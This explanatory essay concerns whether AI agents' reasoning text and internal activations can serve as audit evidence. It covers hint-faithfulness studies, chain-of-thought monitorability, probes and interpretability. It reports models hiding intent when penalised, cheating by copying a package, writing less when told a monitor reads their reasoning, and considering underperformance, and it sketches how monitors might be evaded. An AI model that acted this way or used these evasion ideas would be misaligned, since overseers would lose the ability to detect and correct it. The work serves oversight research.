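Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* made six kinds of hint a standard test. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. In another part of the study, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, led models to exploit hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

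Young ran the experiment on 12 open models with 498 questions and found 10,276 cases where a hint in the text changed the answer. He had two systems judge the reasoning. One was Claude Sonnet 4, and the other searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and three models |
|---|---|---|
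| Someone obtained the answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Data attached to the question contains an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |

The keyword search and Claude Sonnet 4 disagree most about the professor hint, probably because they measured different things. The keyword search counts any mention of the hint, while Claude assessed whether the reasoning relied on it. If a model writes "A professor says B, but let me work it out" and then arrives at B, the keyword search counts the hint as acknowledged, but Claude may not. Young didn't check either system against human labels, so we can't tell which is more accurate.

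With Claude as the judge, the models' acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference. These rates are much higher than those from 2025, but the increase doesn't show that models now disclose more. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its own rate rose to 74.8% in the later one. Young attributes that rise to his more explicit hints, a looser standard of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model.

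Some of the apparent omissions may also be due to chance. Each model answered each question once with a given hint and once without. A model that sometimes answers B and sometimes C might switch to the hinted answer even if the hint had no effect, and its reasoning would still count as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint.

A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the hint appeared in 93% of the reasoning texts and in none of the final answers. An operator who stores only the final answers would lose most of this evidence.

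### Why the text can be useful even when it is incomplete

A model can follow a professor's hint on a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, so these experiments mostly test whether it tends to mention an influence when it doesn't have to. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's tendency to reason in writing ("propensity") from its need to do so ("necessity"). They expect many of the most severe kinds of misbehaviour to require long planning, such as trying to copy its own weights to another computer unnoticed. A model that can't do the planning internally has to write at least part of it down, and by default it writes in language that people understand.

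An investigator or a monitor can also use text that leaves things out, as long as it reveals the behaviour in question. "Monitorability" is the extent to which a reader can work out what a model did, or what affected it, from what it wrote. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a set of tests in which one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about it. Some questions resemble the hint experiment. Others ask which theorem the first model used in a proof, or whether it cheated on a programming task. The monitor's score is the share of cases with the behaviour that it catches, multiplied by the share of cases without the behaviour that it correctly clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Monitors did much better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only actions and answers, and longer reasoning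 generally helped them.

In many examples from practice, the model's written reasoning is surprisingly blunt. Korbak and colleagues quote a model that fell for a planted instruction and wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to recreate a software package, but instead broke into the testing interface, copied the original and submitted the copy. An action log would show the copying, but only the reasoning shows that the agent asked itself whether this was allowed and then wrote "We just need solve. Fine."

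### What training does to the text

Models write this openly partly because of how developers train them. Making its reasoning look good earns a model no reward unless the developer grades the reasoning as well as the final result. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising a model for "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught the model to hide its intent. An auditor who read that model's reasoning afterwards would have thought its behaviour had improved much more than it had.

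Training can also change a model's written reasoning indirectly. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give pleasing answers may change its reasoning too. A reward for brevity could make it leave out steps a reader needs. Even careful monitoring can make the reasoning less revealing. If a developer fixes every training task on which a monitor detects cheating, any cheating that remains will be the kind that leaves no sign in the text.

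A model that does more of its reasoning in activations has less need to write it down. Some researchers change the architecture to allow this. For example, a looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token, so it can do more steps of reasoning without words. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used this technique in GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model. The safety experts Fortune interviewed were more alarmed by the precedent than by the effect on Astra itself, because other companies may take the technique further.

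### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, acknowledges a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Most of the decrease comes from Astra writing shorter reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and sometimes none. The gap mostly closed when both models wrote long reasoning of similar length.

In two groups of tests, the testers' planted change altered Astra's answers, but its reasoning still gave what looked like an independent justification. The hint experiments found the same failure. In one of these groups, which used health questions, Astra's final answers mentioned the planted information more often than Sol's did. The sentence that reveals the influence may therefore be in either the reasoning or the final answer, so an operator needs to keep both.

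The UK AI Security Institute tested how well Astra solves competition maths problems without written reasoning, measuring the problems' difficulty in minutes. Sol had a 50% success rate on problems of up to about 3.6 minutes, and Astra had the same rate on problems of up to 30.9 minutes. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high, because some of the problems may have been in its training data. If the figure is even roughly right, far fewer tasks now require the model to write out its reasoning.

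Astra also has more control over its written reasoning. OpenAI gave models a problem and an instruction about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In one example, Astra had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" and was told to think about anything else. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer, so text written before an answer need not have helped to produce it.

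In these tests, people told the model what to write. But OpenAI also found that Astra wrote much less when testers told it to do something forbidden and merely mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Monitors that also saw its actions did far better in such tests. Actions are less helpful for detecting a model that does badly on purpose, because it looks much like a model that can't do the task. OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra doing this covertly.

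Testers asked Astra to solve maths problems secretly during programming jobs, choosing problems it could solve only with written working. A monitor that saw everything always noticed the secret work. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that a model aware of being monitored can still write out harmless-looking details of a plan, as long as it leaves out the plan itself. That seems right, because maths working is easy to recognise, but a list of server names looks the same in an honest job and a dishonest one.

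The cause of the decline is disputed. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly grade Astra's reasoning directly. It is also confident that the architecture doesn't explain the model's greater control over its text, and notes that this control rose together with the ability to work without writing. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that greater ability explains much of the decline but argues that the drop is too steep for that alone. It suggests that training data may also contribute, because it now contains many descriptions of how AI companies monitor reasoning. OpenAI says it is still investigating. The cause affects whether developers can reverse the trend, but someone reading an Astra transcript today has to be equally cautious either way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

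### Reasoning that the operator never receives

Many operators can't keep the original reasoning text. As the README job showed, the operator of an agent like Codex gets only a short summary and an encrypted block. The summary can leave out important details, or may be missing altogether. OpenAI reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra through the interface that customers use, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks.

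Specialist testers also need the developer's permission to see a model's reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra and could see its reasoning on two of those days. It had never had access to Sol's reasoning, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 as the comparison for how often Astra wrote about being in a test.

Companies may have commercial reasons to withhold a model's written reasoning, but there is also a safety argument for withholding it. Korbak and colleagues note that if users could read all of the reasoning, the developer would come under pressure to train the model to make it look safe, which could make it useless as evidence. They do not recommend either publishing or hiding it.

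An operator that needs the full text can run an open model itself and record the text. With a closed model, it could store the encrypted blocks with the rest of the trail and have the provider agree in advance to keep the keys and decrypt particular blocks after an incident. An investigator can't use the blocks without such an agreement.

### Should the audit trail include it?

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of the Flight Recorder because it is unstable and raises privacy and contractual issues. The hint experiments and Astra's results add the more basic objection that a model's reasoning is an incomplete account of why it acted. If the scaffold copied that reasoning into a formal record under "reason for action", readers would assume it was complete.

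But some differences appear only in the written reasoning. Suppose Mara's agent writes "No database named, presumably staging" and then deletes the table. Now suppose it writes "This might be production, but the task has to get done" and makes the same call. The tool calls, the approval and the damage are identical. In the first case the company should repair its tools, and in the second it should also stop using that agent. Kirgis and colleagues cite a real case in which OpenAI's o3 considered underperforming on purpose in a test, as its written reasoning showed, and then answered honestly.

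A model's written reasoning is better evidence of misconduct than of innocence. A written plan to misbehave is fairly strong evidence, because a model seldom has anything to gain from writing one. Harmless reasoning is weak evidence of innocence, since the model may not have written down the decisive part. Kirgis and colleagues advise that a search for dangerous incidents should above all avoid missing any, and that a few confirmed cases are enough. Reasoning text suits that kind of search much better than it suits an operator's defence, so a retailer shouldn't accept "the agent's reasoning shows that it meant no harm" as an answer.

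If the contract allows it, the reasoning should probably be kept, but outside the main record. As with other sensitive contents, the trail would hold only a hash, and the text would be kept in encrypted storage for a shorter time. Only people investigating an incident should be able to open it. This protects both privacy and the evidence. A developer that faces complaints or fines over embarrassing sentences in its models' reasoning can train the models to stop writing them, and the behaviour may remain.

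## Why does a full record of a network's computation explain so little?

A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced the model, so an investigator may want to record the computation itself. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, because a neural network is ordinary arithmetic and a program can save any number in it. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that lets researchers read the inputs and outputs of every part of a network as it runs, even for Llama 3.1 405B, a model so large that its weights have to be spread over many chips. Customers of commercial models can't do the same, because the providers' interfaces don't give access to these internal values.

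Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a full record of a network's computation is a formal proof that the network turns a particular input into a particular output. They call this the "straightforward explanation" and consider it a poor one because it is neither concise nor illuminating. For the agent that emailed a price list to a stranger, the proof would consist of trillions of correct multiplications and additions, ending with the text of the email. It would also cover only that one input, so it wouldn't show whether the agent would have sent the email without document 17.

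### How large the record is

For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back. The space needed per token to log the stream once per layer is the number of layers times the length of the list times the bytes per number.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the dimensions of the largest one, V4-Pro. It has 61 layers and a width of 7,168. At two bytes per number, an ordinary stream of that size would take

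61 × 7,168 × 2 = 874,496 bytes

or about 0.87 megabytes per token. V4-Pro keeps four such lists side by side, which brings the total to about 3.5 megabytes. The token itself is about four bytes of text.

The 200-call run described earlier, which added 200,000 tokens, would therefore need 0.8 megabytes for its text and 700 gigabytes for its residual stream. If a model like V4-Pro had produced the 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, at ten million tokens each, the text would fill 52 gigabytes and the stream about 45 petabytes. The stream is only what passes between layers, and the numbers inside the layers would take several times as much space again.

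But storage isn't the real obstacle. A network computes its activations from the text and the weights by fixed arithmetic, so someone who has kept both can recompute the activations later, provided the software rounds in the same way. DeepSeek built its software to give bit-for-bit identical results. In daily use, its servers save some intermediate results on disk so that the model doesn't have to process the same opening text twice. One group of these results takes about eight times as much space as the rest, and one of DeepSeek's three options is to store none of it and recompute it when needed.

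So the text and the weights already determine everything in the 3.5 megabytes. The record could still be useful. Writing out a long division also adds no information to the two starting numbers, but it lets a teacher find the line where a pupil went wrong, because every line has a known meaning.

### What makes a boundary worth recording

The useful entries in an audit trail come from interface boundaries, such as the one between the scaffold and a tool. No standard test determines which boundaries are worth recording. A working one, put together here from two older ideas, has three conditions:

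- All influence between the two sides crosses the boundary.
- Little information crosses it, compared with what goes on inside each part.
- Whatever crosses has a fixed meaning, so a reader can interpret every entry in the same way.

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, explains when a short record is enough. He imagines a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe what happens from then on. The whole building takes several days to even out. Simon calls such a system "nearly decomposable". Its parts interact strongly inside and weakly with one another, and in the long run each part depends on the others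 only in an aggregate way. If heat passed through every wall as easily as through the partitions, one thermometer per room would not be enough.

The condition about meaning draws on Parnas (1972). *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* compares two designs for a small program that produces an index. In one design, all the parts read the same tables in memory, so a change in how the program stores its lines affects every part. In the other, a single part stores the lines, and the other parts call it to get, for example, the third character of the second word of line 5. That call means the same thing however the lines are stored. Parnas recommends that each part hide a design decision and that its interface reveal as little as possible about its inner workings.

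Three of the boundaries in the table below lie inside the network: the residual stream between two layers, an attention head, and a neuron. An attention head is a component of a layer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. A neuron computes a single number from the residual stream, and its layer uses that number to calculate what it adds to the stream.

| Boundary | Does all influence cross it? | How much crosses it? | Does it have a fixed meaning? |
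|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Yes, if the agent has no other route to the target | Usually a few hundred bytes | Yes, the tool's definition sets it |
| Function call in an ordinary program | Yes, unless the function also changes shared memory | Usually a few values | Yes, the programmer sets it |
| Residual stream between two layers | Yes | 57 kilobytes per token in V4-Pro | No |
| One attention head | No, V4-Pro has 127 others in the same layer | About 1 kilobyte per token in V4-Pro | No |
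| One neuron | No, thousands of others work beside it | One number | Seldom |

The residual stream captures everything, but it is wide and its values have no agreed meaning. Logging a single neuron's output produces far less data, though it covers only one of many parallel routes through the network. In *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) show that a transformer's structure can be drawn exactly as a diagram of boxes and wires, but they note that its internal components, such as attention heads, typically have no prior interpretation. The diagram therefore shows how the components are connected without explaining what passes between them.

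A written token is a better place to log than any of these internal boundaries. In an ordinary transformer, information from a late layer can get back to an earlier one only through written tokens, yet each token takes up just a few bytes and belongs to a vocabulary that people share.

### The same behaviour with different numbers

An example with only two numbers can show that the residual stream has no fixed meaning. Suppose the first number measures how strongly the text concerns a production database, and the second how strongly it concerns deletion. For some text the stream is (5, 0). A later part of the network reads the production value with the weights (1, 0), multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. Another part reads the deletion value with the weights (0, 1).

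Suppose we now rotate each pair (*x*, *y*) to (0.6*x* − 0.8*y*, 0.8*x* + 0.6*y*). We change the weights that write to the stream so that they write rotated values, and the weights that read from it so that they undo the rotation.

| | Original network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| Logged stream | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Reading for production | 1 × 5 + 0 × 0 = 5 | 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 |
| Reading for deletion | 0 × 5 + 1 × 0 = 0 | −0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 0 |

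The rest of the network receives 5 and 0 in both cases, so the two networks behave identically. The first log looks readable and the second doesn't. The same works for a list of any length. If *h* is the stream, *W* the reading weights and *R* a rotation, then

(*WR*ᵀ)(*Rh*) = *Wh*

because *R*ᵀ reverses *R*. For thousands of numbers there are endless rotations to choose from, and nearly all of them change every number in the log. Apart from tiny differences in rounding, nobody could tell the networks apart by using them.

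Training rewards a network for its output, which is the same for all these versions, so it doesn't favour the readable one. A tool call, by contrast, has to follow the format set by whoever wrote the tool, and would fail if the scaffold swapped the fields for "table" and "database". Inside a network, training sets the writing and reading weights together, and they don't have to follow any outside convention. An auditor who learns what the 4,012th number means in one model can't expect it to mean the same in a separately trained model.

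This freedom is limited by normalisation, in which the network rescales the stream to a standard size before a layer reads it. Rotations still work because they don't change the length of the list as a vector. For example, (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have length 5. Stretching one axis would change the length, so the rescaling would give a different result. An older form of normalisation also subtracts the average of the numbers, which rules out some rotations unless further weights change to compensate. V4-Pro's four parallel lists don't prevent rotation, since the same one can apply to all four.

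Neurons are a more important exception. Each neuron applies a rule to its own number, such as replacing any negative value with zero. Given (3, −4), two such neurons produce (3, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 90 degrees, it becomes (4, 3), which the rule leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (3, −4). The results differ, so rotating the neurons' values changes what the network does. This makes a neuron a definite unit of the computation, unlike a single number in the stream.

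Training can also favour some axes of the stream. Adam, a common training method, adjusts the size of each weight's changes separately. Anthropic researchers led by Nelson Elhage suggested in 2023 that this is why a few positions in the stream often hold unusually large values. A log would show these values clearly, but a reader couldn't tell from their size what, if anything, they mean.

### More concepts than numbers

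A definite unit can also have several meanings at once. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues described a way for a network to store more concepts than it has numbers, which they called superposition. Suppose a stream of two numbers has to represent three properties of a text:

- It concerns a database: (1, 0)
- It is in French: (−0.5, 0.87)
- It is a poem: (−0.5, −0.87)

These directions point to the corners of a triangle. To test for a property, the network multiplies the stream by that property's direction, adds up the results and treats a negative total as zero. For a text that is only about a database, the stream is (1, 0). The test for "database" gives 1, while the tests for "French" and "poem" each give −0.5, which counts as zero. This works for all three properties, as long as only one occurs at a time.

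When a French text is about a database, the stream is the sum, (0.5, 0.87), and both tests give only 0.5. If all three properties are present, the three directions cancel out and the stream is (0, 0). The arrangement works well when the properties rarely occur together, which is true of most pairs of subjects a language model handles.

A reader of the log sees −0.5 as the first number both for a French text and for a poem, because the first number is part of three different patterns. A network with thousands of numbers instead of two has room for a very large number of directions that barely interfere with one another.

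Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in tiny networks trained on artificial data, so they knew in advance which properties the networks had to store. The networks packed rare properties into patterns like the triangle, but when the properties were common, the networks stored only the most important ones, each in its own direction. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, so the evidence there is less direct. But neurons that respond to several unrelated things are common in real models, as we would expect if those models used superposition.

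A network computes with properties usually called features, which are generally not neurons or weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, because researchers have to infer that they exist from their effects. Researchers try to recover features from the recorded numbers with techniques such as sparse autoencoders.

### Removing a part to see what it did

An investigator who can't read a component's output can still switch the component off and see what changes. Kevin Wang and colleagues did this in 2022 with GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". They found a few attention heads that copied the right name to the end of the sentence. When they switched those heads off, the model still did nearly as well, because other heads that had contributed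 little took over.

Researchers call this self-repair. Suppose a head adds 2 points of support for "Mary". When an investigator removes it, a later head that normally adds nothing adds 1.5 points. Support drops by only 0.5, and the investigator concludes that the first head hardly matters, although it supplied the name in the original run. The two documents with the same instruction posed the same problem.

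Thomas McGrath and colleagues found the effect in 2023 when they removed whole attention layers from a larger model. That model had been trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training, so training with missing parts can't be the only explanation. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda later traced some of the effect to normalisation. Removing a component's contribution makes the stream smaller, and normalisation then scales up what remains.

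Removing components in pairs would reveal some of these substitutes. But V4-Pro has 61 × 128 = 7,808 attention heads, which form about 30 million pairs, and a third head could still compensate for the loss of both. Self-repair is usually partial, so removal experiments still give useful evidence, but they don't reliably measure how much each part contributed to the recorded run.

### A chip with every transistor on record

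Networks may be hard to read because they lack clear internal boundaries. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a chip that has such boundaries, the MOS 6502. It was the processor in the Apple I, and a nearly identical chip ran Atari's early game console. Enthusiasts had photographed the 6502 under a microscope and built a simulation that gives the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

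Jonas and Kording simulated the chip running the start of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and analysed the data with methods that neuroscientists use on brains. Engineers know how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check each result against that knowledge. In the table, a register is a small store that holds one number, and the accumulator is the register that receives the results of arithmetic.

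| Method | What it found | How that compares with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one transistor at a time | Removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any of 1,565 stopped none. | The other 385 seem specific to one or two games, but they do general work such as addition. |
| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the screen | A few transistors followed the brightness closely. | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting it. |
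| Average the activity in each region | Regions had rhythms that looked like those of a brain. | The rhythms are a by-product of the computation. |
| Test whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | The registers affect the accumulator. | This is correct, but for *Pitfall* the method missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns matched the clock and the switch between reading and writing memory. | These signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information. |

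The chip's registers would easily pass the boundary test. Each register has eight bits that store a whole number from 0 to 255, so 00101000 means 40. But the trace lists individual transistors, without marking the eight bits as a group or indicating that they form a binary number. An engineer with the chip's documentation could find the 40 immediately, whereas Jonas and Kording's methods had only the chip's activity and a map of its wires to work with.

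Parnas had already noted that his two index programs could be identical once assembled, even though their designers had divided them into different parts. The machine runs only the assembled code, where the boundaries between the parts may not be visible. Those boundaries are recorded in the documents that people use to understand and change the program.

The chip's wiring was somewhat more informative than its activity. *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* describes a program that grouped the transistors in one region of the chip by their positions and connections. Several of the groups had real functions, such as storing a value from one clock tick to the next. Jonas and Kording call such results superficially impressive but nowhere near an understanding of how the processor works.

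Their study shows the limits of standard methods applied without a specific hypothesis, but it doesn't prove that the trace is unreadable. They simulated only the start of each game. They also suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, and that someone who understood binary numbers and could control the inputs might well find the circuit that adds. Researchers who study neural networks can control the inputs, change any number and rerun the model, but they have no documentation to check their answers against. A trained network may also have no boundaries to find, whereas the chip has boundaries that the trace doesn't mark.

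### Choices that are easy to log

Some of a modern network's computation is much easier to record than the residual stream. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many interchangeable blocks of neurons, called experts, and a small component, the router, selects a few for each token. V4-Pro has 384 such experts in every layer and uses six per token, plus one it always uses.

Nine bits can identify one expert among 384, since 2⁹ is 512, so the six choices in a layer take 54 bits. In the first three layers, a fixed formula selects the experts from the token alone, so logging those choices adds no information. For the other 58 layers, the record takes 58 × 54 = 3,132 bits, or about 390 bytes, per token. The whole 200,000-token run would need 78 megabytes instead of 700 gigabytes.

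The rotation argument also doesn't apply to routing. Rotating the stream changes the logged numbers but not the choice of experts, and expert 217 in layer 30 is always the same block of weights. An investigator who reran the price-list agent without document 17 could compare the two routing logs and see where the processing began to differ.

But a record of which block ran doesn't show what the block did. In 2024 the French company Mistral found no obvious link between experts and subjects in its Mixtral model. The choice of expert seemed to depend more on syntax, such as the indentation in computer code. Later that year the Allen Institute for AI reported clearer specialisation in its OLMoE model, so how much experts specialise depends on the model's design. DeepSeek's training includes a small penalty for using the experts very unevenly within one text. An expert that handled only databases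 would be used heavily in any text about databases, so the penalty slightly discourages that kind of specialisation.

The router also determines only which experts process the stream. The content travels in the stream itself, so the router could send two sentences with opposite meanings to the same experts.

Another discrete choice in V4-Pro may interest investigators more. In about half of its layers, the model condenses the earlier text into one entry for every four tokens and then selects 1,024 of these entries for the current token to read. A log of the selections would show which earlier passages a layer could draw on when the model wrote the stranger's address. For a text of a million tokens, the log would take about 70 kilobytes per token, still a fiftieth of the size of the stream.

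Even if no layer selected an entry from document 17, the document could still have influenced the email. The other layers read a more heavily condensed version of the entire text, with one entry for every 128 tokens. The information could also have moved in stages, from document 17 to a later token and from there to the email. The log narrows down the direct routes but not the indirect ones, which make it so difficult to trace causes through a model call.

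### Modules in trained networks

Training can also produce some modularity that nobody designed. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Daniel Filan and colleagues looked for groups of neurons with strong connections inside the group and weak ones to the rest of the network. They found that trained networks usually divide into such groups more cleanly than networks with random weights. They could also make the division cleaner during training, with little loss of accuracy in simple networks.

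This weakens any claim that a trained network has no internal divisions. But a network can be more modular than a random one and still be far from nearly decomposable, and identifying a group with few outside connections doesn't show what those connections carry. Also, most of the networks in the study were small image classifiers rather than language models.

A stronger counterexample is a network that researchers explained almost completely. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a dial with 113 positions, where counting starts again at zero after 112. They found that it turned each number into angles and combined the angles with trigonometric formulas. This short procedure replaces a huge number of logged values and predicts what the network will do with new inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it a plausible example of an explanation that matches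 a network's computation layer by layer. They add that some other published explanations match less closely, and noticeably change a model's performance when researchers substitute them for part of the network.

Nanda and colleagues had advantages that an incident investigator lacks, because their network was tiny and its task was a single mathematical operation with a known structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that this kind of research depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise to new data. The conjecture is unproven, and even if it is true, finding the explanation may take a lot of computation.

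## Can internal states be turned into readable entries?

Even without an explanation of the whole computation, one extra field in the entry for Mara's deletion would help if it recorded, say, how strongly the model's activations indicated a production database when it wrote the call. Researchers have several ways to compute such a field. A reader needs to know what the value means and how often it is wrong before relying on it, and the operator needs to know what it costs to compute.

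### A score from a probe

The simplest candidate is a probe, a small program that computes one score from a network's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

score = σ(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*)

Here the *h* values are the activations, the *w* values are the probe's weights and *b* is a constant. The function σ turns a total of zero into 0.5 and a large total into nearly 1. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the probe raises an alarm. Suppose the activations are (2, 1, 4), the weights are (1, −2, 0.5) and *b* is −1. The total is 2 − 2 + 2 − 1 = 1, which gives a score of 0.73, so a probe with a threshold of 0.9 would not raise an alarm.

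Researchers find the weights by taking activations from examples labeled, for instance, "attack" or "harmless", and adjusting the weights until the scores match the labels. The log entry could then be "cyberattack probe, version 3: 0.73, threshold 0.9, no alarm".

A probe's score takes up a few bytes and needs very little extra computation, because the model has already produced the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate language model would need about 8 billion to read the same token.

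### Why most alarms can be false

A probe can be accurate and still be wrong in nearly all its alarms, if the events it looks for are rare. Suppose one event in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe detects 99% of harmful events and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. Among a million events:

| | Events | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

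Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are correct. For half to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

The alarm is still informative, since it makes harm about a hundred times more likely than before. It is also more likely to be correct when an investigation has already narrowed the search. If one in ten of the remaining events is harmful, about 92% of the same probe's alarms are correct. The reader of a log therefore needs to know how common harm was among the events the probe examined, as well as whether it raised an alarm.

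### Probes in deployed models

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained the probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with a monitor that prompts a language model to classify each request as an attack or not. The table shows a basic probe, which averages its scores over the whole input, and the probe they selected for further experiments.

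| Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on short, ordinary requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| False alarms on very long, ordinary inputs | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Missed attacks in short inputs | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed attacks in very long inputs | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
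| Missed attacks that a model had disguised in a story | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in a long input because hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code surrounded the harmful sentence, and their low scores pulled down the average. The selected probe averages over ten tokens at a time and reports the highest average, so a short passage can still raise an alarm. An agent's input grows with every step, so a company that tested a probe only on short requests might record low scores throughout an attack.

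If one request in 10,000 were an attack, about 1.3% of the selected probe's alarms would be correct, given its detection and false-alarm rates on short inputs. Because attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues weight a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they set the threshold. They also use the probe as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a language model. In their tests, consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash for about 8% of requests gave a lower error than using the probe or the model alone, although the margins of error were wide. They report that their findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini.

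Anthropic has a similar arrangement for requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues tested it on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05%, or 500 in a million. Even if one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at most 100 of those 500 flags could be correct. That many false flags may be acceptable in a system that blocks a reply, but an entry in an audit trail can count against a particular person months later. The trail should therefore record both scores, so that a reader can tell whether the second classifier also flagged an exchange or only the probe did.

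### What a probe's score refers to

A probe can be highly accurate without measuring what its name suggests. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) trained probes to separate 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 others, using thousands of activations per prompt. With so many more numbers than examples, a linear probe can usually separate any two groups perfectly, even with randomly assigned labels. The paper therefore trained the same kind of probe on unrelated pairs of topics, such as food and technology. If those probes score just as well, the political probe's accuracy isn't evidence of anything special about how the model treats politics.

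A probe meant to detect whether a model recognises a request as harmful might also pick up the model's decision to refuse. An investigator would like the score to stay high when the model recognises the harm and helps anyway. If the score measures the decision to refuse, it drops in those cases.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this on 15 open models. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the reply. To distinguish the two explanations, they used requests that some models refused and others answered, because a score that depends only on the request can't match both decisions.

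Scores based on the model's internal states at the end of the request were largely independent of its decision, but they became unreliable when the researchers reworded the requests. In every model, a simple classifier that uses only words and word pairs ranked harmful requests better than Latent Guard, a published monitor that reads internal states. Scores from just before the reply worked better. At the same false alarm rate, the monitor caught 44% of harmful requests, while the models' own refusals caught 32%. But this gain tracked each model's decision to refuse, and part of it came from refusals that the automatic count had missed because of their unusual wording.

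These results are a warning about simple probes trained on little data, and they may not apply to the systems at Google and Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe disagreed with an external classifier more than two external classifiers disagreed with each other, which suggests that the activations added information. But their comparison didn't separate the request from the model's plan. A developer who wants to use a probe's score as evidence should also test which of the two the score reflects, because a score that repeats the model's decision adds little to a log that already contains the reply.

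### Rewriting activations as named features

A probe answers one question that somebody chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder is meant to supply a whole vocabulary. It is a separate, small network that learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of them:

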